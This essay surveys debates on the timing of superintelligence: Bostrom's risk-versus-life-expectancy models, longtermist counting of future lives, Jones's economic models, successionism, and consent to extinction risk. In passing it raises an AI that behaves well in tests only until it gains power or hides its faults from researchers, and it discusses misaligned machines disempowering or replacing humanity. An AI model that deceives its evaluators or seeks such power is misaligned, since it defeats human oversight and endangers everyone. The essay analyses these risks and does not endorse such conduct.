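Impatient people care less about distant centuries, so they have less reason to risk extinction for benefits that would come then. But if life would improve as soon as superhuman AI arrived, impatient people would want that improvement sooner.

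A long wait doesn't make the launch safe. When the power of 0.74 is combined with the 3% rate and the doubled quality, the best delay in the same case is 8.4 years, and a launch after that delay still has a 21% chance of killing everyone.

### Counting deaths

One can check these results by counting deaths. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year out of roughly 8.3 billion. If a launch would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay costs as many lives, on average, as an extra

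62 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.75 percentage points

of extinction risk. A year of research that lowers the risk by more than that saves lives overall. The cures might take years to arrive after a launch, but a delay would postpone them too, so it would cost about the same number of lives at a later date. The cost would be lower if superintelligence couldn't prevent every death.

This count shows a problem with the timing model. To get a life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom gives everyone the same constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, a year. That would mean about 208 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people now alive will die decades from now, when they are old, so the model greatly overstates the harm of short delays.

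Correcting the death rate to 0.75% lowers the threshold for launching from 19% to about 6%, if research still removes a tenth of the risk each year. Someone who puts today's risk at 20% should then wait around 11 years instead of eight months. The wait would be slightly shorter in practice, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

The estimates in the previous section lie on both sides of this threshold. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. If launching today carried that risk of extinction, launching at once would still maximize life expectancy. At 10%, which Evan Hubinger considers too low, a delay of nearly five years would maximize it. Both results assume that safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, but nobody has measured that rate.

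### A pause at the end

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once AGI exists, which he calls a safety windfall, followed by slower gains as the easier problems run out. Before then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on AGI. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research.

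In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is available today. The risk falls by 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. Nearly half of the original risk is gone after 1.3 years, but removing the next tenth takes much longer. The pauses in the table below are Bostrom's, and the last column is calculated from his rates.

| Risk when AGI arrives | Best pause | Risk at launch |
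|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |

He then considers what happens if people can also speed up AGI development. If AGI would normally arrive in ten years and the risk is 20%, the best plan in one scenario is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it.

The advice to hurry depends on the size of the windfall, which Bostrom assumes. If the real system taught researchers little, or learned to hide its faults, hurrying would use up time they needed. Developers would also have to be able to pause. Bostrom notes that the leading company is probably only a few months ahead of its rivals. It might be able to pause for 3.6 months on its own, but a pause of 1.3 years would probably need an agreement or a law.

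Developers could use test results to decide how long to pause. Bostrom imagines developers who think the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time research has reduced the risk by a fifth, they test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has dropped from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers their estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. In the scenario with AGI available today, the best policy leads to an average wait of 1.7 years if the initial risk is really 5%, and 8.6 years if it is 95%.

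Even with testing, the average risk at launch ranges from 4% to 21% across Bostrom's eight scenarios. He designed the tests to be crude, so they can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. He also assumes that dangerous systems fail the tests more often, which wouldn't hold for an AI that behaved well only until it had power.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse another when they needed it. Work could move to secret military projects. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary halt could turn into a permanent ban, which on his assumptions would deprive everyone now alive of their chance of a very long life. He considers a voluntary pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it ends by itself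 when a competitor catches up. These dangers are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, so they can't be weighed directly against the benefits of waiting.

### Who gains from haste

The best launch date differs greatly from person to person. Suppose an 85-year-old has a 10% chance of dying within the year, and research removes a tenth of the extinction risk each year. Her life expectancy is highest if the launch happens as soon as the risk is below 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that everyone would have after the launch, so waiting another year for a safer launch does not lower his life expectancy.

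Many people think society should give extra weight to the interests of those who are worst off. Bostrom argues that this favors launching earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But the argument depends on who counts as worst off. On a view he calls the full cup, a life is complete at about 70, so the old have already had their share and a failed launch would mainly harm the young. Society should then wait considerably longer.

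Bostrom rejects the "full cup" argument. He thinks long lives seem unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, problems that superintelligence might fix. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would have given up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people still want to live, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

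Bostrom accepts that grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake. He replies that young people may likewise want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents, so the two concerns might roughly cancel out. But young people would lose far more ordinary years of life in a failed launch. For example, a grandmother might lose five years, while her grandson might lose seventy.

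The people in charge may not represent either group fairly. *Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a summary on LessWrong, suggests that elderly Western politicians have a personal reason to rush. Bostrom worries about the opposite case, in which decision-makers are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. By the launch date, a new group with the same preference might have replaced them.

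### Would the extra centuries come?

A successful launch in Bostrom's sense is one that people survive and that gives them very long lives. They could survive and get something less. Suppose that after a launch that kills nobody, a person has only a 10% chance of receiving the treatments and otherwise lives the usual 40 years. Life expectancy after such a launch is

0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years,

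and the limit falls from 97% to 77%. If the chance is 1%, the limit is 25%. The treatments might turn out to be impossible or very expensive, or whoever controlled the machines might keep them from others. Bostrom leaves such questions of distribution outside the paper.

People might also get long lives without superintelligence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that ordinary medicine will provide them in time for everyone now alive. Life expectancy without a launch would then be 720 years, and the highest acceptable risk of extinction would be 49%. One reader complained that Bostrom models safety research in great detail but never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine will succeed.

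He does calculate what would happen if death rates fell that far before the launch. With AGI available today and a risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if the discount rate is 1.5%. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving people at low temperatures for later revival, would be a good reason to wait longer. But he said longevity research has been slow and hardly anyone signs up for preservation. He hopes AI short of superintelligence will speed up medicine, which he counts as another reason to pause late rather than early.

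Some outcomes could be worse than death. Another reader thought that a few powerful people might keep everyone else in servitude forever if the machines obeyed only them. A small chance of this could outweigh a very large benefit. Suppose nobody dies at launch, but a bad outcome would last 1,400 years and be ten times as bad as the good one is good. A 9% chance of it would make launching worse than never launching. Bostrom's formula leaves out such lives, since the worst outcome it includes is immediate death.

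But he notes that a launch could go wrong without killing everyone. If misaligned machines kept people alive in comfort, as *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts, even a 100% risk of misalignment could in theory be worth accepting.

### Killing 97% to benefit 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die at launch. A reader asked what the formula implies about a plan that would kill 97% of people now and give the other 3% another 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be

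0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years,

which is slightly more than 40. By that measure the plan is an improvement, though almost anyone would call it mass murder.

Bostrom replied that the simple model is meant to show only when a launch would increase life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also pointed out that some people care about unequal outcomes and not just unequal chances. In the reader's plan, a few people gain from the deaths of the rest, whereas a launch that either saves or kills everybody has the same outcome for all.

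His distinction between life expectancy and acceptability is sound, but the paper blurs it. The table of limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", and Bostrom presents surgery as the right comparison without adding that it holds only for people who care solely about how many years they and others now alive will live.

Equality isn't clearly a reason to prefer the launch, either. The reader's plan would leave about 250 million people alive for certain, enough to rebuild a civilization, while a launch with a 97% risk of extinction would most likely leave no one. Someone who rejects the plan because it kills billions has at least as much reason to reject the launch.

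### What people want besides more years

One commenter objected that Bostrom ignores people's preferences about things other than their own survival. People want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Such preferences also affect patients' decisions about surgery. For example, a mother might refuse a promising operation because she wants to be at her daughter's wedding next week.

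Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences. On children, he referred to his argument that love for parents supports the opposite conclusion. He said most people already can't explain how their devices work, and he thought AI could make the world easier to understand. He said the wish for the world to go on belonged in the analysis from the impersonal view, which he had postponed.

That last answer is hard to accept, because the wish belongs to people alive today. Another critic asked what an elected politician would say about a world in which everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He was confident the politician would call it a catastrophe, though it wouldn't be one if only the length and comfort of existing lives counted.

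Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who don't yet exist, and leave large debts to future taxpayers. Another participant added that birth rates are falling around the world and cited a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. These facts suggest that most people care less about posterity than about themselves and their families, but not that they are indifferent to it. Even a little concern for posterity is enough to change the result.

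One reader tested this by rerunning Bostrom's basic timing model for people who would give up some of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people who care only about their own life expectancy would wait eight months and could expect to live 1,120 years. People willing to give up 10% of that, leaving 1,008 years, would wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. People willing to give up half would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table. Their own lives would still be far longer than anyone's today, as long as the initial risk was 80% or less and the treatments worked.

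### Does the frame decide the answer?

Some critics object more to doing the calculations at all than to the calculations themselves. One said that if only people now alive matter and only AI can save them, it follows trivially that we should gamble everything on AI. He added that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to justify risking humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality.

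The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had long regarded Bostrom as one of the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction of Bostrom's analysis to existing people a "deniability clause". He argues that readers will take the paper as a case for developing superintelligence quickly, and that if anyone objects, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out where one moral view leads. Häggström wants Bostrom to take responsibility for publishing this analysis now and leaving an analysis that counts future people for later, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before he writes the second one.

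Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He guesses that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and people's answers would probably depend on how close to death they were. A defender of Bostrom could say that people would think differently if they understood the benefits, but Häggström considers it paternalistic to gamble with their lives on that basis. He also says Bostrom never asks whether they would have to consent.

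Bostrom had answered similar complaints in the comments on his paper. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it could be part of a more complex view, so its implications were worth working out. Several of his earlier papers had taken the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments make decisions, and he asked whether critics would condemn those too. When one critic said he should have stated his main assumption up front, he replied that it was already in the title, which includes the subtitle *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*.

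He is right that philosophers often study one moral view at a time, and careful readers can tell from the subtitle what to expect. But he conceded that people would probably quote the paper loosely in support of speeding up AI development. Häggström fears that one of them could be Dario Amodei, whom he describes as highly motivated to press ahead.

If only existing people count, the acceptable risk still depends on other assumptions. The highest risk worth taking can be 97%, 44% or 33%, depending on how much people care about distant years and how many years of life they would gain. Using the real death rate can lengthen a delay from eight months to 11 years. But whatever the numbers, counting only existing people means that a world without people in the year 4000 is no loss unless someone alive today would still have been living in it.

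## What changes when future generations or machine successors count?

Human extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. On the impersonal view, that loss could be far larger than the deaths of everyone alive today. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) points out that humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species, and that the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years.

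Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses the longer period to estimate how many lives are at stake. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lived about a century, there would be

10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶

future lives, more than a million for every person alive now. He considers this conservative because it leaves out other planets and minds that run on computers. Including both, he gets 10⁵² lives.

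### Ten million years for one percentage point

With so many lives at stake, even a very long delay can be worth a small gain in safety. Suppose that launching superintelligence today has a 10% risk of extinction, that waiting *d* years would cut the risk to 9%, and that the good future would end a billion years from now whenever it began. To make waiting look as bad as possible, suppose also that the years before the launch are worth nothing. Waiting is still better if

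0.91 × (1,000,000,000 − *d*) > 0.90 × 1,000,000,000,

which is true for any *d* below about 11 million years.

Bostrom reached a similar figure in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He estimated that every second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses over ten trillion possible human lives. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction would lose all of them. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes the paper's advice that anyone who wants to maximize total well-being should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

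In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Nick Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophes include extinction and futures in which civilization survives but permanently wastes most of its potential. A future in which people live comfortably but serve no real function could therefore be an existential catastrophe.

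Counting future lives can change the choice between speed and safety even when their number is far from astronomical. Among people alive today, a year's delay leads to about as many expected deaths as an extra 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk, if a launch would have prevented every death in that year. The table shows how the 0.75-point figure shrinks as more future lives count.

| Future lives counted | Fall in risk that makes up for a year's delay |
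|---|---|
| None | 0.75 percentage points |
| 8.3 billion | 0.37 |
| 100 billion | 0.06 |
| 1 trillion | 0.006 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.0000006 |

Someone who counts only 100 billion future people, roughly as many as have ever lived, should give safety 13 times as much weight relative to speed as someone who counts none.

Waiting has a downside on the impersonal view too, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers carried a 5% risk of extinction per century, and superintelligence would end them, a 20-year wait would cancel out a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival. The figure of 11 million years therefore applies only to a civilization that is otherwise almost perfectly safe.

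### How the huge numbers can shrink

Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, lists four ethical questions on which the argument depends:

- Is it important that people exist in the future?
- If so, does each further period of flourishing add less than the one before?
- Should we discount future benefits?
- Should we maximize expected value even in a single gamble with a low probability and high stakes?

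He answers yes, no, no and yes. A different answer to any of them can greatly weaken the case for waiting.

Discounting has the largest effect. At 1% a year, an endless future is worth as much as 100 years at full value, and the longest worthwhile wait in the example falls from 11 million years to about 13 months. However, the same rate makes one death today as bad as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner who discounts at 3% accepts certain extinction in return for growth of 30% a year, provided the extinction comes at least 196 years after machines take over. Economists have good reason to discount money, since people can invest it, but a death does not matter less because it happens two centuries from now.

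A better reason to count the distant future for less is that humanity may not reach it. If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, humanity can expect to survive

(1 − *r*)/*r*

more centuries on average. With a risk of 20%, that is four centuries. At a billion lives per century, this comes to only four billion future lives, about half the number of people alive now. To expect ten million centuries, humanity would need a risk of about one in ten million per century. Bostrom gives reasons to think the risk could become very low in a mature civilization. No single disaster could reach all its space colonies, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could foresee trouble. If he is right, getting through the next century matters enormously. But anyone who expects one deadly invention after another can't also count on a billion years.

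The argument also has strange implications when probabilities are tiny. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. A government that accepted this would let 99 million people die to improve humanity's chances by one in 100 million. Nobody could measure such a small improvement, and a slight mistake could mean that the policy made extinction more likely. This is a good reason not to sacrifice people for tiny gains in safety. It is less relevant to a launch that might carry a 10% risk, because the case for worrying about a risk that large doesn't depend on an unusual theory of probability.

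Some philosophers answer no to Beckstead's first question. Jan Narveson held that we should make people happy but have no duty to create happy people, because someone who is never born has no life that could go badly and can't complain of missing one. Critics reply that most people think it wrong to conceive a child who is certain to live in agony, so the interests of possible people must count for something. Narveson's defenders can answer that the suffering child would exist and have a complaint, while a happy child who was never conceived would have none. That answer is consistent, but it implies that even a thousand centuries of happy lives would give nobody a reason to create them.

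Forethought accepts that future people matter but rejects maxipok, because many other projects may do as much good as reducing existential risk. For example, suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and would then achieve half its potential. Raising that chance by one percentage point adds, on average, 0.5% of full potential, while raising what survivors achieve from 50% to 51% adds 0.9%. On those numbers, people who care about the long run should spend at least as much effort on the kind of future that survivors get, including how much power they keep, as on survival.

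Shulman and Thornley object in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that a democratic government can't base its policy on the longtermist argument, because it implies that people today should accept extreme sacrifices to reduce existential risk. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

### Riches against extinction

The economist Charles Jones applies that kind of analysis to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). He imagines a planner who chooses on behalf of everyone. In the first model, the planner decides how many years to use advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everybody.

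To compare the two effects, Jones measures the value of life in terms of consumption. A typical American figure is $250,000 for a year of life, about six times what the average American consumes in a year. Let *v* be that multiple, *g* the yearly growth in consumption and δ the yearly risk. One more year of AI gains *g* and loses δ*v*, so the planner stops when

*v* = *g*/δ,

which is 10 in this case. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have less to gain from more goods and more to lose by dying. How soon it climbs from 6 to 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If γ is 2 or 3, satisfaction approaches a ceiling that no amount of wealth can break.

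| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With γ at 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity to make it 55 times richer if it survives. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/δ is only 5. Life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on for any of the three values of γ. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says that people in poorer countries might accept more risk than Americans because an extra thousand dollars is worth more to them.

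In Jones's second model, the whole risk comes at once, and AI can also lengthen lives. With γ at 2, satisfaction is 6 today and can never exceed 7. The planner gives each year 2% less weight than the one before, half of it because of impatience and half because 1% of people die each year. Infinite wealth for everyone, starting now, is therefore worth 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would slowly bring people close to the ceiling anyway, and is worth 325. For infinite wealth, the planner accepts a risk of at most

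1 − 325/350 ≈ 7%.

Now suppose AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. The good outcome is then worth 7 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 467, and the highest acceptable risk rises to

1 − 325/467 ≈ 30%.

A billionaire may get little from another billion, but a second century of life could be as good as the first. The next table gives Jones's limits for the one-off risk.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
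|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

A planner who cares more about future generations accepts less risk if AI brings only wealth and γ is above 1, and the limit falls toward zero as discounting disappears. But if AI also lengthens lives, the planner accepts more risk, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives too. When Jones gives distant centuries almost as much weight as the present one, the planner accepts a risk of about 90% even with γ at 3.

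Jones and Bostrom seem to disagree because they compare different choices. Jones's planner must choose between using AI now and never using it, and "never" means that no later generation lives to 200. Bostrom compares launching now with launching later. If a thousand years of research could lower the risk of extinction from 90% to 80%, it would double the chance of getting all those long lives, and a planner who hardly discounted the future would wait. Jones also says that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and to use calculations like his only then. Results from an online extension of *The AI Dilemma*, revised in August 2025 to correct an error in its code, include cases in which a pause is the best choice.

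*The Economics of p(doom)* extends the analysis and usually finds a much lower acceptable risk. With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, its planner accepts a 45% risk of immediate extinction if γ is 1 but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5. (The paper's text gives 0.0028%, but its table gives 0.28%.) The lower limits come mostly from an assumption about how rich people already are. The results imply that average consumption today is about 47,000 times what a person needs to survive, which would mean someone could live on about a dollar a year. People that rich are so close to the ceiling that more wealth adds almost nothing. At 50 times subsistence, the same formula gives a limit of about 9%.

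If AI is coming anyway, a planner can still pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million that American agencies put on a life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years and that spending could remove half of it. Counting only people alive now, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If one future generation of the same size also counts, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

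Nobody knows how much safety the money would buy. When Jones varied his assumptions in 10 million simulations, the optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. But his main case supports Shulman and Thornley's claim that governments could justify large spending on safety without appealing to 10¹⁶ future people.

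### Dying out and being gone

The planner in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* considers a 10% chance of extinction no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree. Whether they are right depends on two questions that are easy to confuse: how bad it would be for everyone to die, and whether the absence of humanity afterwards would be a further loss.

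In an example that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion people and the second would kill 83 million more. If only the deaths count, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history.

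A superintelligence could also end humanity without killing anyone. For example, it could use honest arguments to persuade everyone to have no children, and the last people would die comfortably of old age about 120 years later. Philosophers hold three main views on such cases.

| View | Everyone freely stops having children | AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dying matters | Not bad in itself | Terrible |
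| Humanity's absence is a further loss | A great loss | Terrible, and a great loss as well |
| Humanity's absence is an improvement | Good | Terrible, but followed by something better |

David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm, holds the third view but opposes killing anyone to bring about extinction. All three camps therefore have reason to prevent an AI from killing everyone, and they disagree mainly about how much else to give up to do so.

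Even if we count only the people who die, extinction could be worse for them than an ordinary disaster with the same death toll. In an ordinary disaster, people can take comfort in thinking that their children or their country will carry on, but the last generation could not. Samuel Scheffler has argued that many activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless to people who knew that nobody would come after them.

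People can also regret humanity's absence without adding up happy lives. Robert Adams, another philosopher whom Bostrom quotes, thinks we owe loyalty to the human future as a vast shared project, which includes the search for knowledge, the effort to build a more just society and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Bostrom adds that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. Neither idea depends on 10¹⁶ possible people having a claim to be born. But without that number, the loss of humanity's future no longer automatically outweighs everything else, so someone who accepts Adams's view still has to weigh that loss against the lives that earlier cures might save.

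### Machines as heirs

If extinction is so bad because future minds are lost, machines with minds of their own might make up for that loss. Successionism is the view that replacing humanity with worthy machine minds would be acceptable or good. The roboticist Hans Moravec offered an early, affectionate version in *Mind Children* (1988), where he described intelligent robots as humanity's offspring. He later wrote that people should give them every advantage and bow out when they could no longer contribute.

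Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, argues that AI will inevitably succeed humanity. His reasons are that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. He thinks people should prepare for this and welcome it. Others want to choose what kind of successor humanity has. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor". One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, objected that AI could simply be a tool that helps people flourish.

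*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas might spread because thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and it hurts less to believe that our replacement would be heroic, desirable or bound to happen. This may explain why some people find successionism attractive, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and the belief that nothing could ever replace us is comforting too.

Successionists usually start from the premise that a being's moral importance depends on its mind, not its species. There are good reasons to accept this. If aliens could love and suffer, for example, it would be wrong to torture them, whatever their biology. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, not as *Homo sapiens*, because he sees no reason to limit what is valuable to one species. By his definition, every human could die without humanity going extinct, so two people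 who both want to prevent "human extinction" may want very different things. The premise implies that good machine minds would matter morally, but not that people should let themselves be replaced by them.

Sutton's argument doesn't show that either. Even if succession is inevitable in the long run, people could still have a choice about when it comes and what the successors are like, just as the certainty of death is no reason to die this year. His point about authority is also weaker than it looks, because countries without a common government agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That was much easier than giving up superintelligence would be, since industry could replace the chemicals fairly cheaply.

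Machine successors might also lack consciousness. Bostrom describes a civilization of such machines that could be rich and brilliant, yet arguably have nobody to enjoy it. Scientists have no agreed test that would reveal this in advance. If an advocate of succession is 90% sure that the successors would have lives as good as ours, and 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the remaining doubt amounts to an expected loss of 10¹⁵ lives. Waiting a thousand years to understand consciousness better would use up only a millionth of a billion-year future, so an advocate who takes the impersonal view should be in no hurry.

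Conscious successors could still have poor values. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* argues against maximizing any single measure of value, such as entropy or a formal definition of intelligence. A commenter agrees, since a cloud of gas might score highly on some such measure, but defends a milder successionism. The commenter would gladly replace many poorer forests with a splendid new kind, but not every forest on Earth, because variety also has value. As an example of a succession that maximizes nothing, the commenter describes replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an older AI model. But copies of one model would have little of the variety that the commenter wants to keep in forests. The comparison also overlooks that people, unlike forests, have plans for the future.

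That difference matters most to people alive today. If machines killed everyone, eight billion people would die against their will, and the machines' happiness would not compensate any of them. A son who would make better use of the family house is not entitled to kill his mother for it. This objection doesn't apply to a slow succession in which people freely had fewer children or gradually changed themselves into something else. Bostrom thinks the second path might be very desirable.

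Someone who wants human beings to exist in a thousand years may be accused of prejudice. Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, a founder of Google, called him a speciesist for worrying about humanity's survival. The term likens preferring one's own species to racism. The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who concluded that the world would be better without us, and thought people could reasonably side with humanity anyway. A mother can save her own child from a fire before a stranger's without believing that the stranger's child matters less, though it would be wrong for her to push the other child into the flames. Similarly, it would be wrong to torture conscious machines for fun, but declining to create rivals that might take over from us is not cruel to anyone.

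Successionists could also have almost everything they want without removing anybody. The Earth receives a tiny share of the sun's output, so on the impersonal view, leaving that sunlight to humans would be a negligible loss, and would keep eight billion people alive, along with the only kind of mind that everyone agrees is conscious.

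## Who may accept a risk of extinction on everyone's behalf?

A surgeon who is sure that an operation is worth the risk still needs the patient's permission. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with heart surgery leaves that step out, but Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers it essential. He imagines riding in a taxi with his two closest relatives when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift. He declines when the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

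Häggström then compares the driver to Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to release GPT-5. A new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also endanger eight billion lives instead of four. The passenger knows the odds, but nobody knows them for a new model. Altman had also asked almost none of the people concerned, whereas the driver asked first. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman even more reason for restraint than the driver has.

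The taxi comparison is a better guide to who should decide than to whether the risk is worth taking, because the possible benefits differ so much in size. A 1% chance of death shortens the life of a passenger with 40 years left by almost five months on average, which is an absurd risk to take to save five minutes. Superintelligence might offer centuries of extra life. If the taxi were taking a dying man to the only hospital that could save him, jumping the bridge might be sensible, but the driver should still ask the passengers first, and the healthy relatives in the back might answer differently from the patient.

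Häggström finds one precedent for risking human extinction, the first nuclear test in July 1945. Before the test, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and thought this very unlikely, but in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable". The people in charge went ahead in secret, during a war, without asking the public. AI companies discuss the danger openly in peacetime, so secrecy doesn't stop them from asking the public.

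### When is it wrong to expose someone to a risk?

Humanity's survival after the release of GPT-5 doesn't show that the release was acceptable. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has still done something wrong. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) explains why by drawing on philosophical work about risk, including the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that each of us has a right not to be put in danger by others, though strong enough reasons can override it. Anyone who creates a risk therefore owes a justification to each person who bears it. Knutsson adds that a larger gain for other people isn't enough to justify an unwanted risk of extreme suffering.

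A risk is hardest to justify when the possible harm is great, the people in danger haven't agreed to it, and the person who decides to take it is the one who profits. A hermit who swims in a dangerous lake does nothing wrong, but it is wrong to risk a stranger's life to make a fortune. Developing superintelligence falls somewhere between these cases. Its developers could become enormously rich and hardly anyone has agreed to the danger, but the public would also benefit if it led to a cure for cancer.

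A possible benefit to the people at risk matters, but it doesn't replace their consent. A doctor may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even to save his life. The kind of benefit matters too. Knutsson thinks it is right to drive a badly injured person to the hospital a little faster, at slightly more risk to pedestrians, but wrong to take the same risk just to make someone's pleasure more intense. By that standard, the hope of curing diseases is a much better reason to take risks with AI than the hope of making comfortable people richer.

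Requiring everyone's agreement would be far too strict. Every car puts pedestrians in some danger, so if each pedestrian had a veto, any one of them could ban driving. Yet Hansson argues that nothing less than a right to opt out should be called "informed consent". Häggström concludes that informed consent, an idea from medicine, doesn't fit projects that affect everyone. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!* he says that, at a minimum, a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

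The world has never voted on whether to accept a risk of extinction, and many people live under governments they can't vote out. A majority of adults would also be deciding for the roughly two billion people under 15, and it isn't obvious that 51% of adults can accept a risk of death for the other 49%. Majorities do sometimes impose deadly risks, as when a parliament votes to go to war, but many constitutions require more than a bare majority to change basic rights. It is easier to argue that launching superhuman AI would need majority agreement than that majority agreement would be enough.

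### Driving, flu and extinction

The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks objections of this kind rule out too much. If it were always wrong to risk other people's lives, he argues, nobody could drive to work, because they might run someone over, or chat with a friend, because they might pass on the flu. Once critics argue about how large a risk is too large, Decker says, they have accepted that only consequences matter. On this view, extinction is one risk among many, because everyone alive will die anyway and extinction only changes when they die.

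He is right that a flat ban on risking other people's lives is impossible. But someone can care about both the size of a risk and who imposes it on whom. Hansson's own answer is that people may expose others to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that also benefits those others. Driving roughly fits, because most people use the roads, drivers endanger each other about equally, and voters can change the speed limit. AI development fits much less well, because a farmer in Malawi can't expose the staff of an AI company to a comparable risk and has no vote on the rules the staff follow.

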